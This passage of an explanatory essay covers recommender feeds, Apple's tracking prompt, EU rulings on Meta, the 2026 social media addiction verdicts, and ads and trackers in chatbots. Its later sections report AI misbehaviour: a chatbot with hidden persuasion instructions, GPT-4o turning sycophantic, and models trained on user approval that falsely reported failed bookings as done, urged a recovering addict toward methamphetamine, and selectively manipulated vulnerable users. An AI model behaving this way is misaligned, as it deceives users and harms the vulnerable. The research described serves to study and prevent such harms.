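Of the results in these experiments, people following new accounts comes closest to the preference shift Russell describes, because they chose the accounts and would keep seeing their posts. His theory fits the other results less well. If the algorithm were making people predictable by making them extreme, partisanship and hostility between the parties should have risen, but neither did. Democrats' views hardly changed. A simpler explanation is that X showed people more conservative posts, which persuaded some of them.

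### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

A chatbot could in principle influence its users more subtly than a feed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

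The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion. The covert version also made people rate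 the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

The gap between 1 point and 21 is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they had the chatbot promote a positive view of social media in conversations on that subject. The effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks.

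These results suggest that hidden instructions are a poor way to change many people's minds on a chosen issue. They are less informative about recommenders, because a feed picks every item and doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise a subject. A system trained on long-run engagement could also push whichever subject works on each person.

### Effects over years

The evidence supports Russell's claim about incentives much better than his claim about history. Training a recommender for long-term results can reward it for changing people, and one recommender learned to do so in a simulation designed to reward it. X's algorithm changed some users' opinions, but no experiment has shown that a feed did this because predictable people click more. The field evidence falls far short of linking recommenders to the resurgence of fascism.

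The null results don't rule out slow effects, however. Suppose a feed moves opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After three months the total is at most 0.03, far too little for Nyhan and colleagues to detect. If none of the effect fades, it reaches 1.2 standard deviations after ten years, an enormous change. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, it never exceeds 0.02. In the chatbot experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect building up, but eight weeks is a short time to look for one. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* likewise suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

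Experiments on individuals also miss anything that affects everyone at once. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm can influence people indirectly by changing what others post. If a political party turns negative because attacks do well on Facebook, as one Polish party reportedly did, people with chronological feeds will see the attacks too. Comparing them with people on the ranked feed would understate the algorithm's effect.

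To test Russell's claim directly, researchers would randomly assign new users to a myopic or a long-run recommender for several years, then show both groups the same unpersonalized items and check whose clicks were easier to predict. Only the platforms could run this test, and it still couldn't measure the indirect effects.

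## How users, regulators and juries pushed back

For a long time, people who disliked being tracked or shown ranked feeds could do little except put up with it or leave. That began to change around 2021, when Apple made iPhone apps ask users before tracking them. Since then, European courts and regulators have rejected Meta's legal grounds for using people's data in ads, and American juries have ordered Meta and YouTube to pay for harm to young users.

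### Apple's tracking prompt

Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track users across other companies' services unless the user turned tracking off in the phone's settings. That month, Apple released iOS 14.5, which required apps to ask first, "Allow [app] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" Users could choose "Ask App Not to Track" or "Allow". Developers could add a sentence explaining why they wanted the data, but they could not change the question.

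If someone refuses, the phone gives the app a row of zeros in place of its advertising ID. Apple's rules also forbid the app from identifying that person in other ways, such as by matching a scrambled email address, but the phone can't enforce this, which is presumably why the button says "Ask App Not to Track". *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found a few still building a shared identifier from details of the phone. Refusing also doesn't stop an app such as Instagram from recording what people do within it.

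Most people refused to be tracked. Flurry, an analytics company, found that about 12% of users worldwide and 4% of those in the United States allowed tracking in the first weeks. A year later, the figures had risen to about 25% and 18%. AppsFlyer, which measures ad campaigns, reported that 46% of people who saw the prompt allowed tracking. The companies' figures differ partly because they don't agree on whether refusals include people who turned off all such requests in their settings.

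In February 2022, Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or 8.5% of its 2021 revenue. Meta's revenue fell slightly in 2022, though a weak ad market and competition from TikTok also contributed. Revenue then grew by about 16% in 2023. Meta had learned to predict purchases from less data, so at least some of the damage was temporary.

Facebook had campaigned against the prompt on behalf of small businesses. In newspaper ads in December 2020, it warned that without personalized ads they would make over 60% fewer sales per dollar of advertising, which would raise the cost of each sale by about 150%. The experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues later found an increase of 31%, so Facebook was right that costs would rise but exaggerated how much. Aridor and colleagues studied online shops after the change and found that the revenue losses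 fell mainly on smaller firms that depended on Meta's ads.

### Whether the prompt favored Apple

Apple defines tracking as combining an app's data with data from other companies. It says it targets the ads it sells in its App Store using only its own data, so by this definition it doesn't track anyone and doesn't have to show the tracking prompt. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported, citing the measurement firm Branch, that Apple's ads accounted for 58% of the iPhone app downloads that came from ads, up from 17% a year earlier.

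In March 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position. It objected to how Apple had tried to protect privacy, not to the aim itself. Apple's tracking prompt did not meet the requirements for consent under European law, so French publishers had to show their own consent notice as well. Users therefore had to consent twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to block it. Apple had at first asked for no consent to personalize ads in its own apps, and later asked only once. Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025, also over the double consent.

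These rulings support the charge that Apple treated its rivals unfairly, but they don't show that people would have welcomed tracking under fairer rules. For its own ads, Apple asked people whether to turn on "personalized ads" and never mentioned tracking. Apple told advertisers that in early 2022, 78% of App Store searches on phones with the newer software came from devices with those ads turned off. That figure counts searches, not people, but it suggests that the alarming word "track" was not the main reason people refused.

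### Meta's legal grounds in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the European Union in May 2018, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data. Meta has relied on three such grounds for its ad profiling.

| From | Meta's ground | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | A contract with the user | Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 |
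| April 2023 | Its own legitimate interests | The EU Court of Justice rejected this in July 2023 |
| November 2023 | Consent, with a monthly fee for refusing | The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 |
| November 2024 | Consent, with a free option that used less data | The Commission kept investigating until Meta agreed to further changes |

The first ground covers data that a company needs to carry out a contract, such as the address a shop needs to deliver a customer's boots. Meta argued that personalized ads were part of the service people signed up for. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's regulator was inclined to accept Meta's argument, but regulators in other countries objected, and the European board that settles such disputes overruled the Irish regulator.

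Meta then claimed a legitimate interest in showing personalized ads, a ground that doesn't require users' consent but does require the company's interest to outweigh theirs. The Court of Justice ruled on both grounds on July 4, 2023, in a case that had started with Germany's competition authority. It held that a contract covers only data use that is objectively indispensable to the service, and that personalization is useful to a social network's users but does not appear necessary. It also held that users of a free network can't reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalized ads without consent, so their interests outweigh the company's.

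That left consent, which the court said a dominant company can validly obtain, although its dominance makes it harder to show that people chose freely. People who refuse must also be offered an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta based its next model on that wording. From November 2023, Europeans could accept ads based on their data or pay for Facebook and Instagram without ads, at €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. Critics call this "pay or consent".

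The European Commission found that the fee broke a newer law, the Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. The act requires them to ask before combining a person's data across services, and to offer people who say no a less personalized but equivalent version. The Commission decided that a paid version without ads did not meet that requirement. Its fine covered only the months up to November 2024, when Meta lowered its prices and added a free option with less personalized ads, some of which people couldn't skip. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, compared the decision to a multibillion-dollar tariff on the company.

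In December 2025, the Commission accepted Meta's undertaking to give people a clearer choice, from January 2026, between fully personalized ads and ads that use less of their data. The Commission said it would then gather evidence on how many people chose each. Consent is therefore the legal basis that remains, provided people can refuse without paying. Meta kept selling ads throughout the more than seven years between the first complaints and this outcome.

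Meta can reasonably argue that nobody is entitled to a free service on their own terms, and many European newspapers also ask readers to pay or accept tracking. But leaving Instagram is harder than switching newspapers, because people whose friends are all there can't bring them along.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

The American cases concerned whether young people could stop using the platforms once they had started. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, in a case about failing to protect children from predators.

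The verdict in Los Angeles the next day dealt more directly with feeds that learn from behavior. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or KGM, testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction worsened her mental health. Her case was a bellwether, a test case meant to show both sides how juries might respond to thousands of similar suits. TikTok and Snapchat settled before the trial.

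The main design features at issue in such cases are autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where someone might have decided to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, both remove moments when the considered self could step in. Recommendations make the next item more likely to appeal to impulse.

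After more than 40 hours of deliberation, a majority of the jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks.

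Google and Meta both asked for a new trial, relying on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on June 9. She held that the law doesn't cover the companies' own design choices, and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7. A spokesperson repeated the company's view that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*). YouTube has since appealed too.

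### Later rulings and settlements

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. In July, the next plaintiff dropped her case against Meta after settling with the other companies. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) describes this as a dismissal without payment. Another trial reached jury selection, but Meta settled on October 30, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled three days later.

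In New Mexico, the second phase of the case went to a judge, Bryan Biedscheid, who compared the platforms to factories and the harm they cause children to pollution. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, hide like counts on minors' accounts by default and limit minors to 90 hours a month. But he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. Huamani and Schuettler report that he reasoned that Meta's competitors use the same features and restricting only Meta would harm it. Meta said it would appeal.

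The largest settlement so far came three weeks later, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland in a case brought by four states. Meta agreed to pay 48 states and several territories at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The judge approved the settlement within hours. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

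By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and none between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. According to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. That partly resolves Biedscheid's concern, since Meta has less to lose from strict limits if its rivals have them too.

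The settlement also covers the features he left alone, though more gently. According to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026), Meta must show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalized feed. It must also interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total. But a feed without personalization may not be better, since chronological feeds showed people more untrustworthy content in the 2020 election experiments.

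More than 1,600 school districts have also sued. The first test case, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, ended in settlements in May. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) criticizes the district's agreement with Google, which entrenches Google's products in its schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm. The district accepted these terms even though it had accused Google of designing an addictive product for its students.

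The year's largest award came from a case about false statements rather than addiction. In September, another New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions about matters including data privacy and its investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that in October a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion. Courts seem more willing to punish false statements about data, which they can check against records, than to decide how much a feed harmed someone.

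### The case against the addiction suits

Critics doubt that the science can support these suits. Psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual doesn't list social media addiction. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) found that 18% of the Instagram users surveyed felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. The paper also argues that the label does harm, because people who think of a habit as an addiction feel less able to control it.

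The evidence on particular features is even weaker. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's lives online, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features are most harmful. She expects the evidence for each to look weaker when researchers test that feature alone, because the features act in combination. If she is right, it is hard for a court to know which ones to ban.

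These objections are much stronger against claims about teenagers in general than against Kaley's claim. Suppose a design lowers the well-being of one teenager in 100 by a standard deviation, which is a serious harm, and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, which almost any study would miss. Livingstone also says there is ample evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to these designs. A jury has to decide only whether the design was a substantial factor in harming one person. For the same reason, its verdict can't show how common such harm is, and jurors can easily be wrong about what caused one person's depression. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of "digital addiction" doesn't show how common such harm is either, since they use the term for problems of self-control, not a medical condition.

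The other objection is about free speech. Meta's spokesperson said that the Los Angeles plaintiff's theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment." On this view, choosing which posts to show is a kind of editing, and newspapers don't owe damages when readers find them hard to put down. Critics also doubt that a jury can separate design from content. They argue that infinite scroll would not have kept Kaley on Instagram if the posts had bored her, so the harm must have depended partly on what the posts were. A two-hour limit also keeps teenagers from useful and lawful speech.

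The US Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. But the majority explicitly left open whether feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" are also protected. YouTube makes an editorial choice when it declines to recommend a flat-Earth video that its viewers would enjoy. It is much less clear what a company is expressing when its software picks whatever a 12-year-old is most likely to keep watching. Autoplay and midnight notifications look even less like editing. The appeals will probably depend on which of these features judges consider expression, and a ruling that protects recommendations could still leave autoplay and notifications open to legal challenge.

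### The privacy paradox

People often say they value their privacy but give their data away for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, offered some MIT students a free pizza in exchange for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more likely to hand over real addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy. By the standard of revealed preference, which infers what people value from what they choose, the students didn't care very much about privacy.

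But what a choice reveals about people's preferences depends on how the choice is set up. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall one of two gift cards and offered to swap it for the other. One was an anonymous $10 card, and the other was a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to the shopper's name. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Fewer than 10% of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

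Apple's prompt was a similar test on a far larger scale. Most iPhone users had left tracking on while it was the default, and an ad company could have cited that as acceptance. Most of those same users refused tracking once Apple asked them, though their values are unlikely to have changed so suddenly.

A simple model can explain this without any paradox. People refuse tracking only if avoiding it is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes to refuse. In an invented group of 100 users, tracking doesn't bother 25. Another 50 would tap a button to stop it but wouldn't look for a setting, 20 would look for the setting but wouldn't pay, and 5 would pay €10 a month.

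| How people can refuse | Cost of refusing | Number who refuse | Number who appear to accept tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch in the settings | Knowing about it and finding it | 25 | 75 |
| A prompt like Apple's | One tap | 75 | 25 |
| Pay or consent | €10 a month | 5 | 95 |

All three rows describe the same people with the same preferences. Real figures vary as widely. In its complaint about Meta's subscription, noyb cited surveys in which 3% to 10% of people wanted companies to use their data for targeted ads. It also cited a statement by a company that runs pay-or-consent schemes that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when refusing costs €1.99 a month. Noyb campaigns against these schemes, but the 99.9% figure comes from a business that profits from them.

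The refusals show that most people would rather not be tracked, but not that they would give up much to avoid it. Someone who taps "Ask App Not to Track" keeps the app and loses nothing they would notice, while the cost falls on advertisers and perhaps on the app's developer. The 99.9% figure suggests that many people would not give up much, although some may refuse to pay because they think nobody should have to buy their privacy back. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that choices like the one in the pizza example reflect a guess about the risk of sharing one piece of data in one situation. People can guess that the risk is low and still care a great deal about privacy in general.

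The prompt is therefore better evidence than the old default about whether people want tracking, but poor evidence about how much they mind it. A system that learned from people's choices under either one would also need information about how hard it was to refuse, just as the assistant in the midnight news example needed information about its user's options.

The same problem came up in the Oakland trial. Instagram had offered teenagers an optional feature, "Take a Break", that nudged them to close the app. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it. The low use is weak evidence about whether teenagers wanted breaks, though someone who relied on revealed preference could conclude that they didn't. Under the settlement, teenagers will get breaks whether or not they ask for them, and their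 records will show many of them stopping at exactly two hours, which will be equally weak evidence of how long they wanted to stay.

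## Chatbots that carry ads, trackers and approval signals

A chatbot gets much richer evidence of what people want than a feed does, because people tell it in words what they are trying to do. OpenAI and Meta now use that evidence to choose ads, and many chatbots pass some of it to outside tracking companies. Developers have also trained chatbots on users' approval, a signal with some of the same faults as engagement.

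### Ads chosen from conversations

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by August it had launched them in countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labeled ad below an answer.

Descriptions of how OpenAI chooses the ads differ. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that OpenAI used the current topic, rough location and device type, but not past chats or memories unless the user opted in to personalized ads. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that past chats and memory can also affect the choice when personalization is on. Pogorelec was probably describing users who had not yet been offered personalized ads. OpenAI did not offer them at first in Switzerland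 or the European Economic Area.

| Service | What the company uses to choose ads | How to avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go, personalization on | Current chat, past chats, memory, reactions to earlier ads | Turn personalization off |
| ChatGPT Free and Go, personalization off | Current chat, general location, language | Pay for a higher plan or, on Free, accept fewer messages and tools |
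| Meta AI | Chats, along with activity on Facebook and Instagram | Don't use Meta AI |
| ChatGPT Plus, Pro and plans for organizations | No ads | |
| Claude | No ads | |

ChatGPT's ads are much like the contextual ads on a news site when personalization is off, and a form of behavioral advertising when it is on. Unlike an ad exchange, which sends details about a person to many bidders at once, OpenAI matches ads to users itself and says it gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. It also says it keeps ads away from conversations about health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18. It estimates users' ages partly from the topics they discuss and the hours when they use ChatGPT, so it relies on behavioral inference even to decide who should not see ads.

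OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent, but it does optimize ads for sales. According to its guide for advertisers, also called *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can pay for views or clicks, or have the system look for people likely to buy. The guide suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. At $40 a sale, the boot shop in the earlier example could afford $3 a click only if at least 7.5% of the people who clicked bought something, instead of 5%. OpenAI presumably expects people who click an ad in a chat to be closer to buying, or to be buying something more expensive.

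In March, OpenAI said that few people were dismissing the ads and that its measures of trust had not changed. The low dismissal rate is weak evidence that people like the ads, since YouTube viewers also rarely used the buttons for rejecting videos.

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's chats with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its other services. In its announcement, Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose ads. Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first, and people elsewhere could opt out only by not using Meta AI.

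Microsoft also shows ads in its chatbot, Copilot. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of ads. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business customers, so it gives up less revenue by making this promise than Meta would. The argument is still good, because how a company is paid affects how much a complaint about sleep is worth to it.

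### Conversation titles as tracking data

Many chatbot companies put the same tracking code on their sites as shops and newspapers do. On a shop's site, a tracker often records the title of the page, such as "Women's walking boots". A chatbot usually gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarizes what the user asked, so the same code records something like "Medication for anxiety".

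In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) traced this process with a browser modified to log what each script reads. In May 2026 they tested 42 chatbots, including 17 built for health, legal or educational questions. Twenty-one of the chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the exact words of users' prompts. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked something about the conversation, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address. A tracker that receives both can connect a question to a named person. The researchers accepted every cookie request, so their results may not apply to people who refuse.

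In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company. Three smaller services (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) shared the text of the conversation itself.

### The IMDEA study of nine chatbots

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, tested the best-known services under different privacy choices. Their paper, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Le Chat and Meta AI. They ran all nine in a browser and eight as Android apps.

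*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in Spain in May 2026, the team asked each service about a medical condition and recorded where the browser or phone sent data. They did this with guest, free and paid accounts, with and without sharing the chat, and after ignoring, rejecting or accepting cookies. They ran each combination only once, because trial runs had given the same results every time. They counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's tracking services as third parties even when the same company owned the chatbot.

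Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the team identified 44 outside organizations. Six of the nine web versions and three of the eight apps sent out information taken from the conversation.

| What the service sent | Services |
|---|---|
| Link to the conversation | Five web versions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok |
| Title of the conversation | Grok, Gemini and Le Chat |
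| Text the user had typed | Grok, for shared chats, and Perplexity's Android app |
| Screenshot of the conversation | Grok, for shared chats |

According to Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, this data usually came with something that identified the user's account, such as a scrambled email address. The recipients of Grok's screenshots included Meta and TikTok.

How much a link reveals depends on who can open it. Grok's conversation links worked for anyone by default, so a company that received one could read the whole chat. A ChatGPT or Claude link opens only for its owner unless the owner has shared it. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner argued that the team's first report overstated its evidence, because only Grok and some Perplexity settings gave trackers access to what people had written. That is a fair point about links, but a chat's title can be revealing even if nobody can open the chat.

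The researchers have no evidence that the tracking companies read any conversations. They placed test links inside Grok chats, and *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the links were opened from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. Some person or program had evidently extracted the links, but the visits alone don't show who was responsible.

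### What refusing cookies changed

Refusing cookies helped only partly. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because OneTrust, which supplies the cookie banners, is listed among the study's tracking services. Cornelißen reports that trackers kept collecting data at four of the nine chatbots. Paying for an account made no clear difference.

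Claude carries no ads, but it can still supply data to ad companies. LeakyLM, the team's first report from May, found that when users accepted all cookies, Anthropic's servers were set up to forward events to 11 outside services. Most were advertising platforms, including those of Meta, TikTok and Google, and the data included email addresses and conversation links. The likely purpose was to measure how well Anthropic's own advertising worked. Anthropic had blocked conversation titles from the data for Meta. Refusing cookies stopped the forwarding, but Intercom, a customer-support company, still received the user's email address and the link to each conversation.

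The May report also found that ChatGPT sent the titles of free users' chats to Google Analytics regardless of their cookie choices. The September study does not list ChatGPT among the services that sent titles, so either OpenAI changed something or the result depended on the test conditions.

The researchers informed xAI, which makes Grok, in April but had received no reply by September, when Grok's links were still public. Perplexity stopped sending conversation links to Meta on April 3, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. In August, OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy, though the researchers don't claim credit for it. The Spanish data protection authority asked for the subject to go before the board of European regulators in June.

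### Chats kept after users deleted them

As Varian predicted, people now confide in digital assistants much as they do in doctors or lawyers. But Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* that nothing like professional secrecy covers what people tell these assistants.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for training models on its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know whether people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and worried that those people would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted.

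OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them, along with "temporary" chats, for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI objected that keeping the chats broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. The agreement did not erase the chats OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI still had to preserve chats from certain accounts the publishers had flagged. In November, Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Those chats were a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, so they were a different set from the ones users had tried to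 delete in 2025.

The judges had an ordinary reason for these orders, since courts often require companies to preserve evidence. But the orders also affected people with no part in the dispute, such as someone who asked ChatGPT about a divorce and deleted the chat an hour later. A company can't promise to delete data if a court can order it to keep that data. If the assistant had never stored the conversation, the company would have had nothing to preserve.

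Companies also keep chats to improve their models. Stanford (2025) reports that six leading American companies feed users' messages back into their models, and that Anthropic made this its default in 2025. Users who object have to find the setting to opt out, as iPhone users once had to do with tracking.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

Developers also learn from what users think of the answers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

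Users soon noticed that the model had become excessively flattering. It praised terrible business ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

OpenAI explained the failure in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. When it trains a model, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs data, along with other changes. Each change had looked helpful, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It wrote that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

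An example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The total reward is the main score plus a weighted thumbs score.

| | Main score | Thumbs score | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

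Training favors honesty at a weight of 0.5 and flattery above about 0.67, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people and the thumbs ratings still correctly penalize useless answers.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged fixes to its ranking formula by the formula's own score. OpenAI said afterwards it would test for flattery before launches and give more weight to testers' impressions.

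### Experiments on training for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model learns mainly from approval. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the simulations of recommenders that change people's preferences. The team had language models play the users and rate the answers, and used those ratings for training. In one setting the model being trained gave emotional support, and in another it booked travel and restaurants through a system that sometimes failed.

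The models learned to do harmful things that earned good ratings. In the booking setting, a model learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. In the emotional-support setting, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity would often have missed the change, because the trained models often did no worse on them.

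In another version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward such behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from what they wrote and to manipulate only them. A company could easily miss this. If it checked 50 conversations with randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance that none involved a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data. Both remedies helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Since the researchers designed the users who rewarded harmful answers, the experiment can't show how common the problem is in real products. It does show that a model can single out such users, which is more precise targeting than Cambridge Analytica achieved.

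Evidence from real people suggests that this weakness in approval signals is common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a reward meant to reflect human approval, then gave people only a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems.

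In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models giving personal advice endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

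That last result makes approval harder to correct than watch time. Someone who stays up late watching random videos often knows the next morning that it was a waste, so YouTube can learn something by asking. But people who were wrongly told they were right about a quarrel may never find out, and would give the same high rating a week later. Flattery also brings people back, which weakens Agarwal and colleagues' hope that return visits would reveal what people value.

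When advice has a visible outcome, it can help to ask customers to rate it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants in two ways. With the usual method, a simulated customer rated the advice immediately, and the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With the other method, the customer rated the advice after seeing a simulation of what happened after the purchase. In a test with real people, the assistants trained on these delayed ratings helped customers more and left them more satisfied. An assistant could collect such ratings from real customers by, for example, asking someone who bought boots a month ago whether they fit.

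## Assistants that learn from everything on the screen

A chatbot learns about people mainly from what they type to it. Some newer assistants also watch what people do in other programs, which brings them closer to the machine Russell proposes, one that would learn from all human behavior. The companies that sell these assistants have published little about how well the assistants understand people, but researchers have built and tested similar systems.

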